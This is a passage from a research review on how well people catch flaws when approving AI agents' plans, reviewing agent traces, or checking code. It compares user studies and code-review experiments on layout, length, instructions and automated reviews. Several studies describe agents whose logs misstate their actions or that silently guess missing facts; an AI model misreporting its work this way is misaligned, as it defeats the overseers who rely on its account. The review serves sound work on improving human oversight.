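The formula for d′ gives a rough estimate of how much greater wariness and better discrimination each reduced approvals of unsafe requests. If people with the bare prompt had refused as readily as people with the consequence screen, but had been no better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, their false-alarm rate would have risen from 8.3% to 14.2%, and they would have approved about 43% of unsafe requests instead of 55%. People with the consequence screen approved 24%. By this estimate, greater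 wariness accounts for about 12 points of the drop, and better discrimination for the other 19.

However, the false-alarm rates are based on only 10 to 17 refusals per screen. Even if all decisions were independent, the rise in d′ from 1.26 to 1.77 would have a margin of error of about 0.54, slightly more than the rise itself. The drop in unsafe approvals is too large to be due to chance, but it is less certain that the fuller screens made people more discerning as well as warier.

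The log and the consequence screen contained the same facts, so comparing them tests the effect of layout. People approved 39 unsafe requests with the log and 29 with the consequence screen. After adjusting for the scenario, the person and other factors, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The consequence screen may therefore have prevented many mistakes or none. People using it also decided about five seconds faster, which is some evidence that they found the facts easier to put together.

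### Violations that one request doesn't reveal

Hossain and colleagues designed the consequence screen for cumulative violations like the one in the invoice scenario. They compared these with local violations, which are visible in the request itself, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient. They report separate results for the two types only for the two fullest screens.

| Unsafe requests approved | Log | Consequence screen |
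|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 (25%) | 7 of 40 (18%) |
| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 (36%) | 22 of 80 (28%) |
| Violations that depend on a link across several steps | 7 of 30 (23%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |

With either screen, people caught cumulative violations less often than local ones, by 10 or 11 points. But people with the log also approved a quarter of the local violations, even though they could see both the request and the restriction, so putting all the evidence on the screen does not ensure that people will use it.

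The consequence statement helped about as much with cumulative violations as with local ones, with improvements of 9 and 8 points. If it worked mainly by connecting distant steps, it should have helped much more with cumulative violations. Perhaps it saved people some reading, but the groups are too small to tell.

The consequence screen made no difference to violations that depended on a link across several steps. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain a chain that runs through several files, and that a diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. But people with the log were already better at catching these violations than cumulative violations in general, so there was less room for improvement.

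The statements in the experiment were all correct. In daily use, software has to work out the consequence, and it will sometimes fail. Hossain and colleagues tested their own monitoring software on 120 violations. It flagged 107, missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. A reviewer who has learned to rely on the sentence above the buttons may be less likely to notice a violation the sentence leaves out. The researchers say the next study should test this by including wrong and incomplete statements.

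### Six ways to lay out the same reasoning

In September 2026, Lim and colleagues reported a direct comparison of layouts for solutions to arithmetic, logic and factual problems. They recruited 50 people through announcements in university classes. In the error-finding part of the study, each person saw six versions of the solution to one problem. Some versions contained a planted error, and the participant had to pick the faulty step or say there was none.

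| Format | What the reader sees | Faulty step located | False alarms | Overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer with no reasoning requested | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Step by step | A plain sequence of steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Majority vote | One of five step-by-step solutions, with the level of agreement among them | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Plan first | A plan, then the solution that follows it | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
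| Sub-questions | A series of smaller questions, each with its answer | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Template | A general method, then its application to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

In the plan-first format, the model plans how to solve a problem and then solves it, and the reader sees both parts afterwards. The reader has no action to approve, so this is a trace rather than an agent's plan. Still, many agents also show a general plan beside a more detailed record of what they are doing, so it would matter if this layout made errors harder to locate.

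The figures come from at most 50 judgements per format, divided between flawed and correct solutions, because each person saw each format only once in this part. Lim and colleagues do not report the counts, but false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would fit 2 and 5 objections out of 26, a difference of three people that could easily be chance.

The gap in locating errors is more convincing. The rates of 95.5% and 57.1% would fit 21 out of 22 and 12 out of 21, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in a single comparison. But six formats allow 15 comparisons, and this gap is one of the largest. The tasks also differed somewhat between formats, because Lim and colleagues planted errors in the factual problems only for the sub-question and template formats. The plain step-by-step and plan-first formats had errors in the same kinds of problem, so comparing those two is fairer.

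Lim and colleagues conclude that simpler traces are easier to verify than more structured ones, but in their experiment people located 90.5% of the errors in the highly structured sub-question format. This may be because that format keeps each question next to its answer. In the plan-first and template formats, the method is in one place and its application in another, so the reader has to look back and forth. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, people supervising OpenAI's Operator complained of something similar when the agent's plan and its actions appeared in separate panels.

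Differences in length, wording or detail could also explain an apparent effect of layout. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt to produce each format, and they acknowledge that the traces differed in all three.

The preferences were also close. Plan-first was the overall favourite of 13 people, while 11 chose step by step and 11 chose sub-questions. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose step by step and six chose plan-first. Plan-first did best on confidence in making a decision, where 16 people chose it and four chose step by step. So most of these participants distinguished the format that reassured them from the one that exposed errors, which a product team would have missed if it had asked only which format users liked best.

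### Why false alarms don't show that people check less

In their abstract, Lim and colleagues associate the preferred formats with both "more false alarms on correct traces" and a low willingness to verify. The results could be read as evidence that people check plans less carefully.

But someone who accepts every solution without reading it never raises a false alarm. People who raise more false alarms may be warier, or they may be checking just as hard as others and getting confused. Suppose a plan says to add up the bills and then divide by four, while the solution divides each bill by four and then adds. The answer is the same, but a reader careful enough to notice the mismatch might report it as an error.

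People who locate fewer errors and also raise more false alarms have more trouble telling flawed solutions from correct ones, which can happen no matter how hard they try. We can't calculate an exact d′, a measure of this ability, because Lim and colleagues report how often people located the faulty step in each format but not how often they noticed that something was wrong.

The researchers had two better measures of checking. They asked participants whether they would verify the reasoning before using it, but left the answers out of their comparison of the formats. Those answers would have shown only intentions, not behaviour. They also recorded how long people spent on each item, but didn't include the times in the results. When participants were asked how far they would rely on the reasoning, the plain step-by-step format scored highest, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.9 for plan-first,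 which doesn't suggest that plans made people unusually trusting.

### A faster display that caught no more errors

Lim and colleagues worked with solutions of about four steps. An agent that browses the web leaves a much longer trace, with dozens of actions and screenshots. In February 2026, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published three studies of how people find errors in such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all of whom worked for a large technology company and had some experience with agents. In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could step in while it worked. In the other two, they reviewed finished work along with its trace. The errors in all three studies were the agent's own, not planted.

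The first study used the ordinary display of the browsing agent Magentic-UI. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, it could not find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three of the six users noticed. Nine of the 12 participants complained that the agent's plans, explanations or screenshots were too long or repetitive.

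The researchers then tried three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a paragraph with links to the evidence, and a "specification" that listed what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked paragraph and 15 of 23 with the specification. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted a verdict of "insufficient information". Each summary came with its own set of tasks, so the flowchart's lower score may only reflect harder tasks.

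Six of the 12 participants said they accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." This is worrying for plan review, because a plan describes only a process. The agent may plan to visit the right website and compare the right prices, but a reader of the plan can't see that it will fail to find one of the prices and guess.

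The third study compared a version of the ordinary display with a new one. Twelve new people each judged eight answers, four with each display, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The new display kept the full trace but added the specification, with a tick, a question mark or a cross beside each requirement. Clicking a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers balanced the tasks and the order of the displays across participants, and asked people to spend about five minutes on each answer.

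Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the overall accuracy, and their averages for each type of verdict make it possible to work out the counts.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| False alarms | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
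| Average confidence when people rightly accepted an answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

People caught 13 errors with each display. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. Catching an error took 41 seconds (15%) less with the new display, but with so few catches, this could be chance.

The change in confidence is the more serious result. With the ordinary display, people who missed an error were noticeably less confident than people who rightly accepted an answer, and that doubt could have prompted them to look again or ask a colleague. With the new display, people were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The evidence is thin, with only 11 misses for each display.

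The green ticks may be one reason accuracy barely changed. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account of its own work, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. A layout that makes a trace easier to scan can also make the agent's mistakes look verified. Another reason, which the researchers offer, is that participants could use a web browser and many did the task themselves. People with less time or interest would depend more on the display, and the study doesn't show which display would serve them better.

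### Do people miss more in longer plans?

Reviewers may catch fewer errors in a longer plan because they have less time for each step. A reviewer who spends one minute on a plan has ten seconds per step if it has six steps, but only two and a half if it has 24. However, a longer plan can also make a missing step easier to notice. "Move the old folders to the archive" leaves unclear whether the agent will check the copies before it deletes the originals. If the plan listed each action separately, a reviewer could see that the check is missing.

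Researchers have mostly avoided the question of length by using short material. Ghosh and colleagues gave all four of their main plans six steps. Zhou and colleagues used mathematics solutions of four to seven steps because they thought shorter ones might make errors trivial to find and longer ones might overburden people. Keeping lengths similar is sensible for comparing layouts, but it removes the variation needed to show whether length matters.

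Hossain and colleagues did vary it. Half of their unsafe requests came at the end of 12-step workflows, and the rest followed shorter ones.

| Unsafe requests approved | Log | Consequence screen |
|---|---|---|
| 12-step workflows | 20 of 60 (33%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Shorter workflows | 19 of 60 (32%) | 16 of 60 (27%) |

With the log, people did no worse on long workflows than on short ones, and with the consequence screen they did slightly better on the long ones. Length therefore did not clearly hurt performance, but this is a weak test. With 60 decisions in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more. The long and short workflows were also different scenarios, and the short ones may have contained subtler violations. Hossain and colleagues do not report the length of the short workflows.

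*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 559 people solved ten logic problems of the kind used in American law school admission tests. They had help from an AI model that was right about only half of the problems. Some people saw just the model's answer, some saw a summary of its reasoning with the answer, and some saw the full reasoning first. People who saw the full reasoning got fewer problems right than people who saw only the answer, which seems at first to show that length does harm.

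However, the full reasoning came from a smaller model than the other two versions, which GPT-5 produced, because OpenAI shows only summaries of GPT-5's reasoning. People who saw the full reasoning also had to press a button to see the answer. Any of these differences could have lowered their scores. The comparison between the summary and the bare answer is cleaner, because GPT-5 produced both. Adding the summary made no difference to how many problems people solved, but it increased their trust in the model. The new display for Magentic-UI likewise made people feel better about the AI's work without improving their ability to judge it.

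### Losing the error in a long run

Zhou and colleagues, in *When Should Users Check?*, came closer to the length of real agent tasks, which they note often take 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes.

In an initial study, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks, for a total of 40 runs. In five runs, the person failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings in which, for example, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, which some users might have preferred. The other three were among the eight runs of a cooking game. In these, people saw that the result was wrong and looked for the cause, but could not find the first mistake. The agent had kept going after it, and they had assumed the agent would correct itself later.

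The researchers do not report how many runs contained an error, so five in 40 cannot be read as a miss rate. But the cooking game illustrates a difficulty that grows with a plan's length. Each mistake can affect the steps after it, so a reviewer of a longer plan has more resulting problems to sort through to find the original mistake.

In the most common error in these runs, the agent's list of actions did not match what it had done, which no reader could have caught from the text alone. In one booking, the list recorded a click on July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. For mistakes like this, having the screenshot beside the list matters more than the list's length.

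In the main experiment, the tasks had 8, 12 or 16 steps, with the error planted early, in the middle or late. People finished faster when the agent paused partway for a check than when they checked only at the end. Pausing saved 17% of the time on the 8-step task, 7% on the 12-step task and 16% on the 16-step task, so the saving did not grow steadily with length. The position of the error made more difference. Pausing saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added about 4.5% when it came late.

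These figures measure time, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how many errors people missed in the main experiment, although some participants found long logs disorienting. The formula for choosing when the agent should pause is also based on the assumption that a person who checks always notices any error. Once the user has approved a step, everything before it is assumed to be correct, and the search for errors covers only later steps. If people miss errors at these pauses, as they do in every experiment on approval, an early mistake could escape all the later checks.

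### More steps, more chances to go wrong

Length matters even if it doesn't affect reviewers' attention, because a longer plan has more places for an error. Suppose that an agent gets 2% of its steps wrong and that reviewers catch 60% of flawed plans, whatever their length. About 11% of six-step plans would contain an error, compared with about 38% of 24-step plans. After review, about 5% of all six-step plans would be flawed but approved, compared with about 15% of all 24-step plans.

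This is one reason to be careful with advice to split a big job into several small plans. If the steps are the same, the agent makes the same total number of errors. Splitting helps only if catching an error early prevents others, or if people read short plans more carefully, which nobody has measured.

### Testing length and layout on the same plan

An experiment could measure the effect of length with the plan for clearing the shared drive. In the flawed version, the first step reads "List project folders that nobody has opened since 2023", without the exception for Harlow. Experimenters could lengthen this five-step plan to 20 steps by breaking the other steps into smaller ones, or by giving the agent a bigger job that needs 20 steps, such as one that includes updating links and notifying the owners of each folder. The faulty line would be the same in all three plans. If people missed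 it more often in both long plans than in the short one, length itself would be the likely cause. If they missed it more often only in the plan for the bigger job, the cause would more likely be the amount of work they had to think about.

An experiment could test layout by showing half of the people with a 20-line plan one continuous list and the other half the same lines grouped under five headings. Some plans should have the flaw near the end, because its position may affect whether people catch it, as seems to happen in code review. Each flawed plan would also need a version of the same length without the flaw. A long plan gives people more to object to, and without these versions researchers could mistake a rise in false alarms for greater vigilance.

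The experiment would have to be larger than most of those so far. If people catch 60% of flaws in short plans, experimenters would need roughly 390 verdicts on flawed plans of each length to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 50% in long ones. About 200 people could supply these if each reviewed two short and two long flawed plans, mixed with clean ones. The software should also record how long people spend on each plan. If they spend no more time on a 20-line plan than on a five-line one, that alone could explain a lower catch rate. A follow-up could then require a minimum reading time to see whether the difference disappears.

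## How do the results compare with planted defects in code review?

Code reviewers also miss many planted defects, often about half. In one experiment, 32 of 33 reviewers overlooked a password leak when nobody had asked them to look for security problems. Reviewers' expectations strongly affect what they find. There is weaker evidence that a defect's position matters and that reviewers concentrate on whatever an automated tool has flagged. These influences plausibly apply to plans too. However, no known experiment has shown people the same flaw in both a plan and code, so any comparison has to combine separate studies.

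In code review, programmers read each other's changes before adding them to a shared program. Researchers can plant a defect by, for example, deleting a check or replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". The reviewers see finished work, although the program is usually not in use yet.

### Reading a program or running it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave three small programs each to 42 advanced students and 32 professional programmers. A journal published the study in 1987. Participants used a different technique on each program:

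- **Code reading.** They worked out what each piece of code did, built up a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification, a written statement of what the program should do.
- **Functional testing.** They chose inputs based on the specification, ran the program without seeing its code, and checked the results.
- **Structural testing.** They read the code and wrote tests that would run every statement in it. Only then did they receive the specification and compare it with the program's output.

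The study used four programs of 145 to 365 lines, with 34 faults in total. In two of the programs, the original programmers had made all the faults. The other two also contained planted faults, so the catch rates combine planted and natural faults.

On average, participants found 50% of a program's faults. The professionals found the most faults by reading. The differences Basili and Selby report between techniques imply rates of about 60% for reading, 50% for functional testing and 39% for structural testing. The students found no more faults by reading than by functional testing.

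This is encouraging for plan review, because users can read a plan but can't run it. However, these readers used a laborious method, and the professionals averaged nearly three hours per program. The result is weak evidence of how well someone would catch errors by reading a plan for a minute.

Running a program didn't ensure that people saw its faults. On average, the participants' tests made 68% of the faults visible in the output, but participants noticed only 70% of those. The professionals estimated that they had found 75% of the faults, when they had found 50%.

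Code readers found about 56% of the faults that consisted of missing code and 54% of those that consisted of wrong code, so omissions were no harder to find. This seems to conflict with the prediction that reviewers will overlook missing steps in a plan, but these readers had a specification to compare with the code. For instance, the plotting program ignored points with negative values, which a reader could discover by checking the program against its specification. The result therefore applies more to dropped constraints, which a user can check against the request, than to missing steps that the request never mentioned. There were also only ten omission faults, and they may have been easier to find for other reasons.

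### Telling reviewers what to look for

A reviewer may miss a defect they know enough to recognise because they are looking for something else. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested this with 146 people, most of them software developers. Each reviewed about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays, without knowing the study was about security.

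The code accepted information from users without checking it properly. In one version, the program inserted the user's text directly into a database command, so an attacker could enter their own command, a textbook vulnerability called SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an unfair benefit by entering a negative one.

Of the 80 people who reviewed the first version, 52 (65%) found the flaw. Only 14 of the 66 who reviewed the second version (21%) found its flaw, although both flaws had the same basic cause and a similar fix. People may therefore catch flaws they have learned to recognise but miss equally simple ones that look unfamiliar.

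Braz and colleagues then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) and asked those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen of the 28 people who had missed the SQL injection now found it, but only seven of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Sixty people, or 41% of all participants, missed the flaw both times. No group looked again without a warning, so the second look itself may have helped.

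The code also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 participants had found in their first review. Nobody reported it during the second look. The warning may have narrowed people's attention to security, or they may have noticed the bug and thought it irrelevant. Eight people who missed the unchecked number said they had mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability, so anyone simply counting rejections would have wrongly recorded them as catching it.

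Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of instructions more directly in *Less is More*. They divided 150 people into four groups and gave everyone the same 160-line change to a website's registration system. The change contained two vulnerabilities. It wrote users' passwords to an error log, and it scrambled passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

| Instructions | People | Found the password leak | Found the outdated method |
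|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Look for security problems, using a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Look for security problems, using a 7-item checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

With the instruction, the catch rate for the two flaws together rose from 12% to 54%, making it about four and a half times as high. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it).

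The checklists brought no significant further improvement, even though both contained items about the planted flaws. Many people evidently knew how to find these flaws but had not thought to look. One participant who received no security instruction wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Users of an AI agent could similarly assume that the software has screened a plan for danger before showing it to them.

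However, nobody reviewed a clean version of the code, so the instruction may have made people better at recognising insecure code or just more willing to object.

### Defects in the last file

Reviewers also seem to pay more attention to what they see first. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and Çalikli (2022) examined comments on 219,476 pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a program). They found that files near the top received more comments, even after they adjusted for other differences, such as the number of added lines.

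The number of comments is a poor measure of how well reviewers catch defects. A reviewer could leave ten remarks about style in the first file and still miss a serious bug there. For this reason, *Does Order Matter?*, a 2026 study of file order, distinguishes review activity from review effectiveness and uses later bug fixes as a measure instead.

Fregnan and colleagues ran an experiment with 106 people, 72 of them practitioners. They planted two defects in different files and swapped the files' positions for half of the participants. Position made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if half of reviewers found that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

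Position affected the detection of only one of the two defects, so it is unclear how general the effect is. The result also doesn't show that users give little attention to the last step of a plan. A code reviewer may tire or lose interest after several files, while a reader can see all of a six-step plan at once. Position seems more likely to matter in a plan that runs over several screens, but this is an inference from code review.

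### Defects spread across several places

Some defects are visible only to a reader who combines information from different parts of a program. For example, one part might record a distance in miles while another treats it as kilometres. Software researchers call such defects delocalised, and they resemble cumulative violations in an agent's plan.

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, tested whether people with better working memory find more defects in code review. Working memory holds information for a short time while a person uses it. Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, reviewed one small and two larger changes to an open-source program. The researchers had planted additional defects in the changes, and they measured the working memory of 45 participants.

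People with greater working memory capacity found more of the delocalised defects. The association was moderate for these defects and almost absent for other kinds. This fits the idea that reviewers can lose track of one part of the code by the time they reach another. But Baum and colleagues measured people's memory and did not change it, so other differences between people could explain some of the association.

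Participants also found a larger share of the defects in the small change than in the larger ones. That supports the common advice to submit code in small pieces. But the small and large changes necessarily contained different code and defects, so length may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers also varied the order of the parts. They argued that a good order puts related parts close together and gives readers information before they need it. The results tended to favour such orders but were not statistically significant, and the study had fewer participants than the researchers had calculated they needed.

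Whether reviewers neglect the last file is a separate question, because a defect there might be easy to find if the part that explains it comes just before. The steps in a plan usually follow the order of the work, so software can't freely rearrange them, but it could show an earlier step beside a later one that depends on it.

### Does an automated review draw attention away from other defects?

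An AI tool can review code before a person does and list the problems it finds. The person might then search the rest of the code more thoroughly or look mainly at the listed places.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, compared three conditions in an experiment with 29 developers. They planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews, 24 in each condition:

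- Reviewers started from scratch.
- Reviewers started with a review by GPT-4, which they could edit or extend.
- Reviewers started with a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers had written it, but told participants that an AI tool had.

| | From scratch | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
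| Issues of any kind reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Median time | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Reviewers who started with these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as people who started from scratch. They would have reached about 71% if they had kept the issues GPT-4 found and caught half of the rest. They reported more issues overall, but the additional ones were mostly less serious.

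This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the list discouraged people from searching elsewhere. GPT-4 may have found the same easy issues that people would have found on their own, and missed the same hard ones. In that case, the combined result could be 50% even if reviewers searched as thoroughly as before. A direct test would compare how often people found the issues that GPT-4 missed, with and without its review. Tufano and colleagues do not report that comparison.

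The lines people commented on are stronger evidence. Reviewers given an automated review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, while those working from scratch differed more in which parts of the code they commented on. Individual reviewers with the automated review did not comment on significantly fewer lines, so the reduced variety matters most for a team that relies on several reviewers to find different problems.

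People were right to keep nearly all the comments in the complete review, because those comments were correct. They took no less time than people without help, so they probably did not accept the comments blindly. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

Catching half of these issues is not the same as catching half of the dangerous steps in a plan. About 34 of the 48 planted issues, such as duplicated code or misleading comments, made the code harder to maintain but did not make the program do the wrong thing. GPT-4 is also old by 2026 standards. A newer model would miss fewer issues, but reviewers might then look even less closely for the ones it missed.

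### Looks Fine to Me: supervising a coding agent

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest of these experiments to the use of AI agents. In it, 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers, were asked to supervise an AI agent that wrote short Python programs. They judged finished code, not a plan.

Each participant did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the last two, it had a silent defect, which broke one of the task's requirements but passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them that the checks covered only basic functions. The code had to pass the checks before participants could move on.

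| Task | Silent defect | Defect fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes when one begins just as another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people from their second class | 3 of 12 |
| Report the status of gym machines | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Uses the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 |
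| Merge duplicate tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds, which it should subtract | 9 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Because results differed greatly between tasks, a different set of six tasks could easily have produced a much higher or lower rate.

Dissanayake and colleagues used recordings of participants' messages, tests and edits to work out where each attempt succeeded or failed.

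| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Tested a relevant requirement, but not the one the code broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed it without a targeted check | 2 |

Participants had the most trouble deciding what to check. In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never made a check aimed at a particular requirement. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 tasks where they had evidence that could reveal it.

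The table also shows that participants noticed about 45% of the defects and fixed 39%. They had less difficulty with repair than people did in *Plan-Then-Execute*, perhaps because these participants could test a correction and their programs followed the ordinary rules of a language they knew.

### Why generic checks failed

In one task, the program should total members' charges by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored both refunds and cancelled charges.

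Suppose a member pays $40 and later gets a $40 refund. The balance should be zero, but the faulty program gives $40. A test with these two entries reveals the defect. A test with an approved charge and a cancelled one is also sensible and relevant to the task, but it misses the defect because the program handles cancellations correctly.

Many participants did not get that far. They reran the supplied example, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. Rerunning the example gives the same answer, so it can't reveal a mistake that affects only other cases. Asking the agent to check leaves it to decide what could have gone wrong, and it may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the defect. One participant said of the supplied tests and required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

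In 34 of the 43 tasks where people failed to fix the defect (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated themselves almost a point more thorough, on average, on the task where they succeeded.

People also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. The longer time includes making the repair, so it doesn't show that an extra five minutes of checking would have helped. On successful tasks, people spent a larger share of their time without typing (62%, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

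Between the two halves of the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. Their success rate on silent defects then rose from 28% to 51%. They did not make additional checks more often, but they aimed more of their checks at the requirements. One participant who had failed a task said, "That made me think there might be a trap in the questions." Practice could also explain the improvement, since everyone saw their results, which left no comparison group.

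A visible failure may have had a similar but brief effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. But the second figure comes from six people, and overall, participants fixed about as many silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

### What probably carries over to plans

Researchers have measured several influences in code review that they have hardly tested with plans. The closest results from agents mostly concern single actions.

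| Influence | Measured in code review | Closest evidence from agents |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | An instruction to look for security problems raised the catch rate from 12% to 54% | Yan's participants refused no more overreach when the assistant had said it would ask about actions it was unsure of |
| Scattered evidence | People with greater working memory capacity found more delocalised defects | Hossain and colleagues' participants approved cumulative violations more often than local ones |
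| Position | One of two defects was harder to find in the last file | No known test of catch rates in plans |
| Size | People found a larger share of the defects in a small change | In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people did not clearly do worse on longer workflows |
| Earlier flags | Reviewers concentrated on lines that an automated review mentioned | Some of Tang and colleagues' participants looked only at the product the agent had selected |

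The studies gave participants different cues, which may explain why their results on expectation appear to conflict. Braz and colleagues told reviewers what kind of problem to look for, while Yan's participants knew only that the assistant might be unsure. Asking users to "check whether this plan deletes anything you need" would therefore plausibly help more than asking them to "review this plan carefully". Nobody has compared the two requests on the same flawed plan, and the more specific one could make people miss other kinds of flaw.

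The overall catch rates are much less comparable. In one case, people found half of the faults in a program over three hours. In the other, they refused 60% of an assistant's unrequested actions, spending eight seconds on each. These tasks are too different for the two figures to show whether plans or programs are easier to review. Even within code review, changing the instructions or the defect moved the catch rate by 40 percentage points or more.

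### What reviewers of a plan can't do

A reviewer can run code if the program is complete enough, but a user has to imagine the result of a plan. With the plan for clearing a shared drive, the equivalent of the refund test would be to ask what happens if the copying stops halfway. Asking that may lead the user to notice that the agent will delete files it has not copied. Checking only whether the plan looks complete is the same kind of generic check as rerunning the supplied example, which some participants did.

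Code also has tests, which can expose an obvious defect without any effort from the reviewer. Software can check some properties of a plan too, such as whether it involves a forbidden website. But before the agent acts, there is no output to show that it misunderstood what the user wanted. Most flaws in a plan are therefore silent in Dissanayake and colleagues' sense, though this is an analogy they did not test.

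One advantage users have over code reviewers is that they wrote the request and know what they meant by it, while reviewers often have to judge work against somebody else's specification. Experiments that give participants an invented request remove this advantage, and may make dropped constraints seem harder to catch than they are for the person who set them.

Plans can also make a mistake easier to see than code does. If the agent had proposed to "add approved charges and ignore refunds and cancellations", a user who had read the requirements could have objected without knowing Python. But the agent might equally have proposed to "merge classes that overlap", which is correct, and then written code that also merged classes when one began just as another ended. Nobody could have found that defect in the plan, and only one of the 12 people given that code fixed it.

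## What helps reviewers catch more?

The aids with the best record tell reviewers what to look for or show them facts they did not have. Code reviewers caught far more security flaws when someone asked them to look for such flaws, and users stopped more unsafe actions when the screen included the agent's history. There is weaker evidence that questions about a plan's assumptions help. Aids that recommend an answer are riskier because they tend to help when the recommendation is right but make people less likely to notice when it is wrong. An average over both cases can hide this harm.

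### Pilots and a poor route

Computers proposed plans for people to approve long before language models existed. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. The pilots had flown commercially for 9,300 hours on average. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each version of a planning program:

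- **Sketching.** Pilots drew a route on a map, one point at a time, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- **Suggestion on request.** Pilots could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain.
- **Automatic suggestion.** The computer displayed a suggested route from the start, and pilots could still use the other tools.

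All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the program suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain and sent the aircraft east, between two severe thunderstorms that could have merged. A route to the west was better. The flaw came from the program itself, and the researchers chose the case because of it.

In the second case, the computer suggested a good route, passing north of a storm where the winds were favourable. The southern routes that some pilots drew took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel.

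| | Sketching | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route (third case) | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Missed the efficient northern route (second case) | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

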